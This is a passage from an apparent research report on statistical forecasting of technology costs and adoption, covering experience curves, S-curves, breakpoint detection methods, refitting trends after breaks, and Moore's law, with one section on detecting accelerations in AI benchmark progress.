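The reason is that cumulative production grows very smoothly. Each year's output is a small addition to everything produced before, so a good or bad year hardly changes the total's growth rate. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for this smoothing:

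$$\sigma_x^2 \approx \sigma_q^2 \tanh(g/2)$$

Here $g$ is the average growth rate of annual production, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_x$ are the standard deviations of yearly growth in annual and cumulative production, respectively. When annual production grows by 10% a year on average, $\sigma_x$ is only about 22% of $\sigma_q$.

If cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate $r$, and each 1% increase in it changes cost by $\omega$%, then cost changes at a nearly constant rate of $\omega r$ a year, which is Moore's law. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated an $\omega$ of −0.38 and an $r$ of 0.318, so $\omega r$ is −0.121 a year. Estimating the cost trend directly also gives −0.121.

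Nagy and colleagues explain that if production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. Their database had too few such cases to compare the laws. The near-tie in the hindcasts therefore comes from periods of steady growth, and it is poor evidence about which law would do better around a trend break.

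According to Lafond and colleagues, an earlier study, Alberth (2008), concluded that experience curves were vastly superior to time trends. Alberth measured horizons in doublings of cumulative production, from one to six, whereas the later hindcasts used calendar years. The data and the statistical model differed too, so it is hard to tell why the results disagreed. Lafond and colleagues also cite evidence against experience curves from Magee and others, who measured experience by annual patents and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially.

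Forecasters who use an experience curve still have to decide whose experience to count. A manufacturer might learn only from its own design and region, or from everyone's. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that several defensible choices led to materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate. The error bands in the hindcasts don't include this uncertainty, because all the hindcasts used the same version of the model.

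### Experts and models on energy costs

Many energy forecasts come from asking experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took expert forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies, generated statistical forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws as of past dates, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

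The models did better overall than the experts, and their ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Union summary of the research, adds that the models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and that no forecast covered more than ten years. Experts also seem to be overconfident, since their forecasts for 2030 generally had narrower ranges than the models'.

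But both experts and models underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies, along with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. Six technologies that benefit from the same policies are not six independent tests, which affects how much weight the result deserves. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement by the research centre CMCC, Laura Díaz Anadón, one of the researchers, cautioned that the findings cover one period and a group of correlated technologies.

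In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, by contrast, long-range progress tended to be slower than forecast. Their data were mostly on chemicals, many of them from before 1972. Because results differ so much between periods and industries, forecasters have no good reason to adjust every trend in the same direction.

Wind power costs fell far faster than experts had predicted in a 2015 survey. When experts were surveyed again in 2020, their cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than those made in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Many clean technology cost projections are still too high, especially for solar power and batteries, according to recent research cited in *Clean technology cost projections* (2025). In contrast, Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United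 States were too low by a factor of about three.

Experts may be more useful if they judge the technology and leave the cost forecast to a model. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and others asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then matched the answers to the rates at which similar technologies had become cheaper. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. This result is encouraging, but it covers only three technologies, and a wide range can easily overlap with actual costs.

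Way et al. (2022) used statistical forecasts of this kind to estimate the cost of future energy systems. They concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions compared with staying with fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. Comparing their forecasts with costs since 2022 would be a stricter test than any hindcast, because nobody could have tuned the method to data that did not yet exist. No such comparison seems to have appeared.

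### Competing growth curves

Forecasts of how widely a technology will spread face a problem that cost forecasts can often ignore, because adoption has a ceiling. An exponential trend may fit well for years and then fail as the market fills up. Forecasters use S-curves to allow for this, and the curves differ in how early growth starts to slow. In the family that Wagenvoort favours, the growth rate is

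$$r = k\left(1 - (Y/L)^\beta\right)$$

where $Y$ is current adoption, $L$ is the ceiling, and $k$ is the initial growth rate. A $\beta$ of 1 gives the familiar logistic curve. A smaller $\beta$ makes growth slow down earlier, and the Gompertz curve is the limiting case as $\beta$ approaches zero, with $k$ rescaled. Wagenvoort found that about 2/3 worked best across 120 technologies.

Wagenvoort backtested the curves by forecasting from the points where each technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its eventual ceiling. At the 5% point, 68 of the technologies had enough data for a forecast. The curve with a $\beta$ of 2/3 beat the logistic curve at every horizon. The Gompertz curve was slightly more accurate at short horizons, but its forecasts were systematically too low and its ranges far too narrow. The Bass model, which treats adoption as a mix of independent innovation and imitation,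 performed poorly.

Even from the 5% point, the typical forecast with the best curve was within a factor of two of the actual value, in some cases up to 100 years ahead. But every technology in the dataset went on to reach at least 80% of its ceiling. A forecaster at the 5% point can't know that a technology will get that far, or that it is now at 5%. Wagenvoort also used the full dataset to choose $\beta$ and to widen the forecast ranges, which were too narrow at the upper end. Once adoption passed about 15%, the errors were larger than they should have been if the model were correct, so the model is missing some part of how technologies spread.

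The Gompertz curve, which later proved badly biased, was the preferred curve in an earlier version of the research. Farmer reported results for it in a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, describing a dataset of 47 technologies. Wagenvoort explains that when technologies grow at different rates and start at different times, their average can look like a Gompertz curve even if each follows a logistic one. Backtesting each technology separately avoids this problem.

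S-curves also tend to predict the slowdown too soon. Wagenvoort showed in simulations that standard fitting methods put the ceiling too low, and that this can persist even after a technology has completed 30% of its growth. Early in the curve, growth is almost exponential and the data contain very little information about the ceiling. Solar power is still at that stage. Wagenvoort's 90% range for its output in 2050, corrected for overconfidence, is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, while the range in the working paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues is 18 to 290. The central forecasts are close, at about 80 and 85, so the two versions differ mainly in how long exponential growth can continue.

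## How breakpoint detectors perform when the answer is known

Researchers have tested breakpoint detectors on simulated series and on real series in which people marked the breaks by hand. Detectors do well in these tests when the series is long, the change is large and sudden, and the noise is independent from one observation to the next. Most technology series are short and have correlated noise, and detectors do much worse on series like that.

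### Segmentation with a penalty for each break

Segmentation methods cut a series into stretches and fit each stretch separately. For a random walk with drift, the input is the yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost, so a trend break appears as a change in their average. The method fits one average to each stretch and adds up the squared distances from it. More breaks always reduce this total, so the method adds a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each of the $k$ breaks and chooses the dates that minimise

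$$\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} \mathrm{RSS}_i + \beta k$$

Here $\mathrm{RSS}_i$ is the sum of squared residuals in stretch $i$. A common penalty is $2\sigma^2 \ln n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of observations.

In the earlier solar example, prices fell at 0.10 a year for 33 years and then at 0.20 for five, with yearly shocks of 0.15. If the measured averages matched these rates exactly, adding a break would reduce the sum of squared residuals by 0.043. The penalty for adding a break to a series of 38 yearly changes is 0.164, so the method would report no break. The doubled rate would have to last about 50 years to outweigh the penalty. The earlier figure of 13 years assumed that the analyst had chosen the date in advance and accepted a difference of two standard errors as proof.

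Methods in this family differ mainly in how they search. Binary segmentation finds the best single break, splits the series there, and repeats the search in each part, so it can't undo an early mistake. Economists widely use a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron that finds the best set of dates for each possible number of breaks. The analyst then chooses the number with further tests or with a rule such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which sets the penalty from the length of the series. PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), finds the exact minimum of the penalised total. It works through the series in order, stores the lowest total up to each point, and drops any earlier break date that can no longer be part of the best solution. *Selective review of offline change point detection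 methods* (2018) says this speeds up the search considerably and lists uses on DNA sequences and physiological signals. With 38 yearly changes, speed hardly matters, and the choice of penalty has far more influence on the result.

### Searching for one break at an unknown date

Economists often use a sup-F test, which checks for a single break. For every possible date $\tau$, the analyst divides the difference between the average changes before and after it by the standard error given earlier:

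$$Z_\tau = \frac{|\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}|}{\sigma\sqrt{1/\tau + 1/(n-\tau)}}$$

When only one rate can change, the F statistic is essentially the square of $Z_\tau$, and the test uses its largest value over all dates (the supremum, hence "sup"). For a single break, this is nearly the same as penalised segmentation. A break at $\tau$ reduces the sum of squared residuals by $\sigma^2 Z_\tau^2$, so a penalty of $2\sigma^2 \ln n$ sets a threshold of $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ on $Z$, or 2.7 for 38 changes.

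The threshold has to be higher than usual when searching for a break, because each extra date tested adds a chance of a false alarm. At one date chosen in advance, $Z$ exceeds 1.96 in 5% of unbroken series. A series of 38 changes has 37 possible dates, and if the results at those dates were independent, at least one would exceed 1.96 in 85% of unbroken series. The real figure is lower, since neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way. Dividing the 5% among the 37 dates keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% and gives a threshold of about 3.2. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, show that this kind of correction is stricter than necessary. They find it simplest to set the threshold by simulating many unbroken series.

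They also found that when the noise is independent, false alarms cluster near the start and end of a series. This is a problem for monitoring current progress, because the newest data are at the end. Hidalgo and Seo explain in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* that many tests therefore exclude dates near both ends. A test that excludes 15% at each end, a common choice, can't report a break in the last five years of a 38-year record. Even when no dates are excluded, recent breaks are harder to detect. In the solar example, a change in the middle of the record would give a $Z$ about 48% larger than the same change five years from the end.

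A break that barely passes the threshold will usually look larger than it was. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated series of 100 points with a change of half a standard deviation in the middle. The test found the change about half the time, and the estimated change was too large by 62% on average. With 400 points, or with a change twice as large, the test found it more than 97% of the time and the overestimate fell to 6% or 7%. The test detects a small change mainly when noise exaggerates it, so extrapolations from a newly detected acceleration will tend to overshoot.

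Tests for one break can also mislead when there are two. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give an example in which the slope of a series changes at points 400 and 600. Even with no noise, a test for a single change in slope puts the change at point 500.

### Updating with each new observation

Bayesian online detection is designed for data that arrive one observation at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible run length, the time since the last break. Each new observation raises the probability of the run lengths that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. The method also moves some probability to a run length of zero, in case a break has just happened. An analyst can raise an alarm when short run lengths become more likely than long ones. The result depends partly on how common the analyst expects breaks to be. One standard setting is a break every 100 observations on average,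 or one a century in annual data.

Detection delay depends on the alarm threshold, so a fair comparison of online detectors has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) does this for autocorrelated noise. It sets thresholds that give a 5% chance of a false alarm in a sequence of 10,000 points and measures the delay after a break at point 5,000. Few technology series have even 50 points, so an analyst would have to recalibrate the thresholds for them.

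### Detectors compared with human judgement

For the Turing Change Point Dataset, van den Burg and Williams (2020, *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*) collected 37 real series for testing detectors and had five people mark the abrupt changes in each. The annotators were data scientists and machine learning researchers, and they weren't shown names, dates or units, so that they couldn't use what they knew about history. Van den Burg and Williams also included five simulated series to check the annotators. Four had a known break, which the annotators found in 17 of 20 attempts. The fifth had no break, and nobody marked one.

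The paper's 14 algorithms consist of 13 detectors and a baseline that never reports a break. The main score, F1, combines the share of reported breaks that match an annotator's mark with the share of annotators' marks that the detector found. A reported break counts as a match if it is within five observations of the mark. The table gives average scores for selected methods on series with a single variable.

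| Method | F1, default settings | F1, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| At most one break | 0.653 | 0.773 |
| Never reports a break | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Wild binary segmentation | 0.365 | 0.482 |

At default settings, only four of the 13 detectors had a higher average score than the baseline, and none was significantly better. This is partly because the score counts the start of each series as a break that every method finds. On a series where all five annotators marked the same single break, a method that reports no breaks still scores 0.67.

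False alarms were the other reason. No annotator saw a break in one series, the daily balance of someone's bank account, but all 13 detectors reported at least one at default settings. Judging by the scores, binary segmentation reported three false breaks and Bayesian online detection about 40. Ten of the 13 correctly reported no breaks on the simulated series of independent noise, so a detector can pass a test on artificial noise and still fail on real data.

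The tuned scores are much better, but no real user could obtain them. Van den Burg and Williams tried up to 2,424 combinations of settings for a single method and kept whichever scored best against the annotators' marks on each series. Bayesian online detection rose from 0.662 to 0.886 this way, which shows how much hindsight can improve a backtest.

None of the 37 series tracks the cost or performance of a technology. They include oil prices, measles cases, home runs and the movements of a honey bee. The total length of the world's railways over 37 years is the closest in subject, and on it binary segmentation scored 0.85 and the baseline 0.54. The annual GDP series for Argentina, Croatia, Iran and Japan, which have 24 to 59 points, are probably the closest in form. On those four, Bayesian online detection averaged 0.84 and the baseline 0.80, while binary segmentation and PELT both averaged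 0.64.

Four series are too few to rank the methods, and the comparison was somewhat unfair to binary segmentation and PELT. Their default versions look for changes in the average level, which changes in a growing series even if the growth rate never does. An analyst looking for trend breaks would give them growth rates instead. The scoring was generous for annual data, since a margin of five observations means five years either way.

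### Short series and correlated noise

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Li (2026) tested binary segmentation with BIC on simulated ecological series of 10 to 50 points, about as long as most technology series. A run counted as a success if the method found the right number of breaks. For a single break, an 80% success rate required 30 points if the change was twice the standard deviation of the noise, and 50 points if it was 1.5 times.

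Most changes in technology trends are smaller than that. The doubled rate in the solar example is a change of 0.67 standard deviations in the yearly figures, and the acceleration in memory chip prices in the late 1990s was about 1.1 standard deviations. Li's results suggest that even 50 years of data would not be enough to detect either change reliably.

Correlated noise made detection harder still. In series of 18 points with two breaks of five standard deviations each, the success rate was 75% with independent noise. It fell to 52% when 30% of each deviation carried over into the next observation, and to 35% when 60% did.

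PELT seemed far more robust, with success rates of 85% to 91% under the same amounts of carry-over. But Li simulated no series without breaks, so the study provides no false-alarm rate for either method. Li produced the study with an automated research system, and some results look odd. For example, the summary table shows adequate power to find two breaks in 10 points but not in 15, 20 or 30.

Li's penalty for PELT is another concern. It depends on the noise level, which Li estimated from the differences between successive observations. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz warn that positive autocorrelation makes this estimate too low, because neighbouring observations resemble each other. The low estimate reduces the penalty, although positively autocorrelated data need a higher one.

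Suppose neighbouring yearly changes have a correlation of 0.45, as in Farmer and Lafond's preferred model, and an analyst who ignores this correlation tests one date chosen in advance at the 5% level. By a rough calculation, the false-alarm rate is about 16% if the analyst knows the true noise level and about 29% if the analyst estimates it from successive differences. Searching over many dates would raise both figures. Mistaking a random walk for noise around a straight line causes even more false alarms, as in the earlier example, where two-thirds of the series showed false breaks.

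Simulations of other detectors give similar results. *Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data* (2016) warns that penalties designed for independent noise can produce more false breaks when the noise is positively correlated. In *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026), PELT and two other common methods tended to report many false breaks when the noise had a complex dependence structure.

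Sup-F tests have the same weakness. O'Reilly and Whelan, in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that these tests report false breaks too often when a series is highly persistent, meaning that it returns slowly to its average. Diebold and Chen (1996) had already studied the problem in *Testing structural stability with endogenous breakpoint*. O'Reilly and Whelan's remedy is a bootstrap, in which the analyst generates many artificial series that have no break but resemble the real one in other ways, runs the test on each, and sets the threshold from the results. This brought the false-alarm rate close to the intended level.

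Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz suggest raising the threshold to allow for the correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.45, the threshold would have to be 38% higher. In their simulations, a standard test with a corrected threshold found breaks almost as often as a test built for correlated noise, unless the correlation was about 0.7 or more. But the analyst has to know the correlation to set the threshold. With 14 yearly changes, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.27, so a true value of 0.45 could easily be estimated as 0.2 or 0.7.

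### A simulated acceleration in AI progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on artificial data meant to resemble AI progress. Its framework combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to estimate one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which later sections discuss, uses the same approach.

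Ho and colleagues simulated new models whose capability rose along a straight line, at a pace based on the real trend of about 0.55 units a year. At a set date, such as the start of 2027, the line suddenly became two, four or eight times as steep. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. In their example settings, 600 models appeared over ten years, each deviating from the line by a small random amount. Each model was scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores near 0% or 100%. This left at most seven or eight scores per model, compared with about seven in the real dataset.

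The detector received only the scores. It used them to estimate the models' capabilities, fitted a line with a single bend mainly to the frontier models, and compared the slopes before and after the bend. If the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a chosen threshold, the detector reported an acceleration. The researchers don't state the threshold for the simulations, but they used 2 on real data.

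They report that the method reliably detected a doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and the acceleration affected all models, but they don't give a hit rate. In simulations with no acceleration, the detector falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation window. They describe the method as ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

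The short delay and the high false-alarm rate probably have the same cause. A few months of new models give only a very uncertain slope, so the ratio can pass the threshold quickly whether or not the trend has changed, and some of the quick detections may have been luck. The detector also found an eightfold acceleration hardly any sooner than a doubling, which is suspicious because the larger change should be far easier to see. Li similarly found that tests for rising variance before a break gave a warning about 73% of the time however large the break was, and concluded that the tests were probably responding to noise.

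In Ho and colleagues' simulations, noise had the largest effect on how long detection took. Raising noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did. The paper gives the smaller share as 25% of models in the main text but 10% in the appendix.

Breaks may have been easier to detect in the artificial data than in real data, because each model's deviation from the trend line was independent of the others. Three months after a doubling, capability is 0.14 units above the old trend, nearly three times the example noise level of 0.05. If shocks to AI progress accumulate, as they seem to in technology costs, a gap of that size would be much weaker evidence of a break.

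The simulated break was also instantaneous. Epoch AI, the research institute where three of the five researchers worked, says in its summary of the paper that real accelerations might be more gradual and may need different methods. If the rate of progress rose steadily and took a year to double, capability would be only 0.017 units above the old trend after three months. The gap would take about eight and a half months to reach the size that a sudden doubling produces in three.

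### Hit rates, false alarms and delays by study

None of these tests measured all three quantities. A dash in the table means the study gave no figure for that test, and "SD" is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Study and test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz: change of 0.5 SD, 100 points | About 50% | – | – |
| Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz: change of 0.5 SD, 400 points | Over 97% | – | – |
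| Van den Burg and Williams: human annotators, simulated series | 17 of 20 | 0 of 5 on pure noise | – |
| Van den Burg and Williams: 13 detectors, default settings | – | 3 of 13 on pure noise, 13 of 13 on a bank balance | – |
| Li: binary segmentation, one break of 2 SD, 30 points | About 80% | – | – |
| Li: binary segmentation, two breaks of 5 SD, 18 points, 60% carry-over | 35% | – | – |
| Ho and colleagues: doubled rate of AI progress | – | 38% on average (14% to 54%) | 2 to 3 months |

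## Whether forecasts improve when the trend is refitted after a detected break

After detecting a trend break, a forecaster can estimate the rate of change from the whole record or only from the years since the break. Using the whole record biases the estimate because it mixes the old rate with the new one, while using only the years since the break makes the estimate noisy because there are usually few of them. In theory, a forecaster should start moving towards the new rate long before a statistical test would confirm the break. But when researchers used real economic data and had to estimate the break date, relying only on recent data often made forecasts worse.

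### The break-even point

Suppose a cost follows a random walk with drift, with independent yearly shocks of standard deviation $K$, and the drift changed by $\delta$ on a known date. The forecaster has $m_1$ yearly changes from before the break and $m_2$ from after it. The average of the recent changes is an unbiased estimate of the new drift, with an expected squared error of $K^2/m_2$. The average of all the changes has a smaller variance, but a share $m_1/(m_1+m_2)$ of them reflects the old drift, so the estimate is off by that share of $\delta$. Its expected squared error is

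$$\left(\frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{K^2}{m_1+m_2}$$

This is larger than $K^2/m_2$, so that refitting wins, when

$$\delta > K\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_1}+\frac{1}{m_2}}$$

The right-hand side is one standard error of the difference between the two rates. The horizon doesn't affect the break-even point, because it multiplies both errors by the same factor and future shocks add the same amount to each forecast's error.

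A significance test requires a difference of about two standard errors, or about three if the analyst searched for the break date. This is stricter than a forecaster needs, because the test is designed to limit false alarms, whereas the forecaster only wants the smaller expected error.

The forecaster can also combine the two estimates. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimise the expected squared error. If the true difference is $r$ standard errors, the best combination gives weight $r^2/(1+r^2)$ to the recent rate and the rest to the whole-record rate, so each gets half at the break-even point.

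The table shows this for the earlier solar example, in which prices fall at 0.10 a year for 33 years and then at 0.20, and $K$ is 0.15. The errors are root-mean-square errors in the estimated yearly rate.

| Years since break | Difference in standard errors | Error, whole record | Error, recent years only | Error, best combination | Weight on recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.085 | 30% |
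| 2 | 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.074 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 55% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 66% |
| 13 | 2.0 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 81% |

From the third year after the break, the refitted trend forecasts with a smaller error than a trend fitted to the whole record. That is ten years before the difference reaches two standard errors. When shocks are strongly correlated ($\theta = 0.63$), refitting gives the smaller error from about the fifth year. Combining the two forecasts gives the smallest error in every row, and the combination already puts 30% of the weight on the recent rate after one year.

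### When the size and date are unknown

The table assumes that the forecaster knows the true change in drift. An observed difference also contains noise, which adds one to the expected square of its ratio to the standard error. If the true difference is one standard error, the root-mean-square observed difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. This suggests a rough rule of refitting when the observed difference exceeds 1.4 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of two. An analyst who sees solar prices fall at the doubled rate for five years is almost exactly at the 1.4 threshold, so the two estimates are about equally good choices.

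Not knowing the date of the break harms forecasts more. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, calculated how large a break must be for refitting to improve the forecast when the date has to be estimated. The threshold is about 3.0 standard errors if the break came 15% of the way through the record, 2.0 if it came in the middle, and 1.2 if it came 85% of the way through. Late breaks are the relevant case for someone monitoring current progress, and the penalty for not knowing the date is small there. If the forecaster dates a late break slightly too early, a few old observations enter the estimate, and the reduction in noise partly makes up for the bias.

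Boot and Pick also built a test of whether refitting would improve the forecast, which requires stronger evidence than showing that a break occurred. When the break date is known, an observed difference must reach 2.6 standard errors to show an improvement at the 5% level, compared with 2.0 to show a break. When the date is unknown, it must reach between 3.4 and 4.9, depending on when the break came, compared with 3.0 for a standard test. The low break-even point justifies an early partial shift towards the new rate, but it is a poor reason to discard the old data as soon as a detector signals a break.

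### Weighting without a break date

Pesaran and colleagues developed what they call robust weights for forecasters who don't know the date. They averaged the best weights over every possible break date, which gives an approximate formula for year $t$ of a record with $T$ yearly changes:

$$w_t \propto -\ln\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

The formula does not work for the final year, so that year gets the same weight as the year before. In a record of 38 changes, the last five get 39% of the total weight, compared with 13% under equal weights and about 70% under the best combination for the solar example.

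The test used simulated series of 50 observations, each with a break five observations from the end. The table gives the mean squared error of one-step-ahead forecasts as a percentage of the error from weighting the whole record equally. Break sizes are in standard deviations of the yearly shocks.

| Method | Break of 0.5 | Break of 1 | Break of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, date and size known | 91% | 63% | 28% |
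| Refit after the estimated date | 106% | 86% | 34% |
| Robust weights, no date needed | 94% | 81% | 66% |

Refitting made forecasts worse after the small break, because the detector often missed it or put it in the wrong place. After the large break, refitting was almost as good as knowing the truth, while the robust weights gave the old data far too much influence. On these results, the robust weights are probably safer for changes as small as the doubled solar rate or the acceleration in memory chip prices.

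A forecaster can also estimate the rate over successively longer windows, from the last few years up to the whole record, and average the results. Recent years count for more because they are in every window. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, studied this method for a random walk whose drift changes. In simulations of 100 observations, averaging was more accurate than refitting after an estimated break when the drift changed by up to 0.75 standard deviations, and less accurate when it changed by 1. When there was no break, averaging raised the mean squared error by only about 1% of the shock variance.

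Exponential smoothing, which lowers the weight on observations by a constant percentage for each step back in time, also doesn't require dating the break. Pesaran and Pick found that its performance depended mainly on that percentage. A 5% reduction per step did better than averaging forecasts across estimation windows after large breaks and worse after small ones, while a 1% reduction did the opposite.

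Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, simulated a different kind of model and reached similar conclusions. Averaging across windows worked best after a small break, and dating the break worked better after a large one. They also used the estimated date and size of the break to calculate how much old data to keep. This generally did slightly worse than discarding all the old data, because both estimates were unreliable. Their theory does usefully suggest keeping more of the old data when the series has become noisier since the break.

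### Results on economic data

Economists have the most evidence on whether these methods work outside simulations. Stock and Watson (1996), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, examined 76 monthly US series and 5,700 relationships between pairs of them. They found widespread instability, but forecasting models that adapted to it had limited success in beating models that did not.

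Boot and Pick's explanation is that many breaks are real but too small or too old to matter for forecasting. They made one-month-ahead forecasts for 130 US economic and financial series, using ten-year windows. With their simpler forecasting model, a standard test found a break in 22% of the windows, while their own test found one worth acting on in 10%. With a more complex model, the figures were 11% and 4%. Where at least one test found a break, using the stricter test instead of the standard one reduced the mean squared error by 5% with the simpler model and 7% with the more complex one. This is fairly direct evidence that forecasters who refit after every statistically significant break refit too often.

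Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth in nine industrial countries between 1994 and 2009. Compared with using the whole record, using only data from after the last estimated break raised the mean squared error of one-quarter-ahead forecasts by 11% or 19%, depending on how they weighted the countries. The robust weights lowered it by about 10%. But from 2001 to 2006, few methods improved on the whole record at any horizon, and at longer horizons the robust weights often did worse.

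In Pesaran and Pick's forecasts of weekly returns on 20 stock index futures, averaging forecasts from estimation windows of different lengths gave errors about 3% smaller than refitting after estimated breaks. The difference was statistically significant for fewer than half of the series. Averaging was barely more accurate than using the whole record, so most of the difference arose because refitting made forecasts less accurate than using the whole record.

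### Damped trends

A damped trend starts at the recent rate of change and gradually slows. If the estimated drift is $\hat\mu$ and the damping factor $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat\mu\left(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^\tau\right)$$

In the M3 forecasting competition, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, damped trends were more accurate on average than trends extended at full strength. The competition used 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics, where rapid growth often fades.

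Technology costs are a harder case for damping, because a damped forecast eventually levels off. With a decline of 0.20 a year and a $\phi$ of 0.9, the predicted cost after ten years is 31% of the starting level, compared with 14% without damping, and it never falls below 17%. In the example, solar module costs had already fallen by 0.10 a year for 33 years, so a forecast that improvement will stop seems too pessimistic. A forecaster could instead damp only the excess over the old rate, so that the decline slows from 0.20 towards 0.10. The forecast for year ten would then be 20%, compared with 37% under the old trend and 14% under the new one. The reasoning is the same as for the weighted average, but the competitions did not test this method.

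### How far this applies to technology

The break-even formula applies well to technology costs, because it assumes the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond prefer for them. The results on economic data transfer less well, because Boot and Pick had 120 monthly observations in each window. Most technology series contain far fewer, so their break dates would be even harder to estimate.

Refitting also has a larger effect on technology forecasts, which usually extend further into the future. Five years after the break in the solar example, refitting reduces the mean squared error of a one-year forecast by 12% and that of a ten-year forecast by 35%, because errors in the estimated rate matter more at longer horizons. For the same reason, refitting to a false break would do more harm to a long-range forecast.

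The closest evidence from technology is Farmer and Lafond's comparison of fitting windows, which supports using a long record by default. But they compared windows across all forecasts, not just those made after a break, and longer windows can forecast better overall even if breaks are common. Suppose a typical technology improves by 0.10 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.10, and its rate of improvement sometimes doubles. By a rough calculation, a window of four changes would forecast better than one of 16 only if at least about 70% of the longer windows contained a doubling.

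All these calculations also assume that the new rate continues. Suppose the rate of the solar decline did double for five years, but may return to its old value on the day of the forecast. Refitting on those five years then beats fitting the whole record only if the new rate has more than about a 79% chance of continuing. For the weighted average in the table, the threshold is about 57%.

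## Trend breaks in Moore's law and computer hardware

Refitting a trend after a break improves forecasts only if the new rate lasts. Computer hardware is a good test of how often new rates last, because engineers and economists have measured it for decades and reported many breaks. Most of the reported slowdowns lasted, but the best-known acceleration, in the decline of chip prices, ended the same year Jorgenson published an explanation of it.

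### Moore's revision of 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. By then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, so his prediction of a thousandfold increase was too high by only a factor of two.

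In a 1975 speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore forecast that growth in the number of components per chip would slow. He split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors: 20 from larger chips, 32 from finer lines, and about 100 from what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking at the old pace, but so little wasted space was left that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He suggested that by the end of the decade the number of components might double every two years instead of every year. His figures imply a slightly faster pace, since larger chips and finer lines together gave a factor of 640 in 16 years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

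According to Mollick (2006), Moore had expected the gains from clever design to run out once a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, reached the market. These memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth in the number of components per chip slowed almost at once. By the late 1970s the number was doubling about every two years, as Moore had forecast, but chips had fewer components than he had forecast because the slowdown came early.

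The slower rate persisted. According to Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, the area of a chip component shrank about 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014, halving every 2.4 years on average. Chips also grew larger. A breakpoint detector could not have identified the slowdown as early as Moore did, because it needs data from after the break, whereas Moore reasoned from the causes of the trend.

Mollick also points out that people kept changing what Moore's law referred to. In 1965 it described the number of components that gave the lowest cost per component. By the early 1980s people treated it as a rule about memory chips, and their charts omitted microprocessors, which held fewer transistors for their size. Later versions had computer performance doubling every 18 months. These changes made the law look more accurate than any single version was, so a fair backtest has to fix the metric in advance.

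### The faster fall in chip prices

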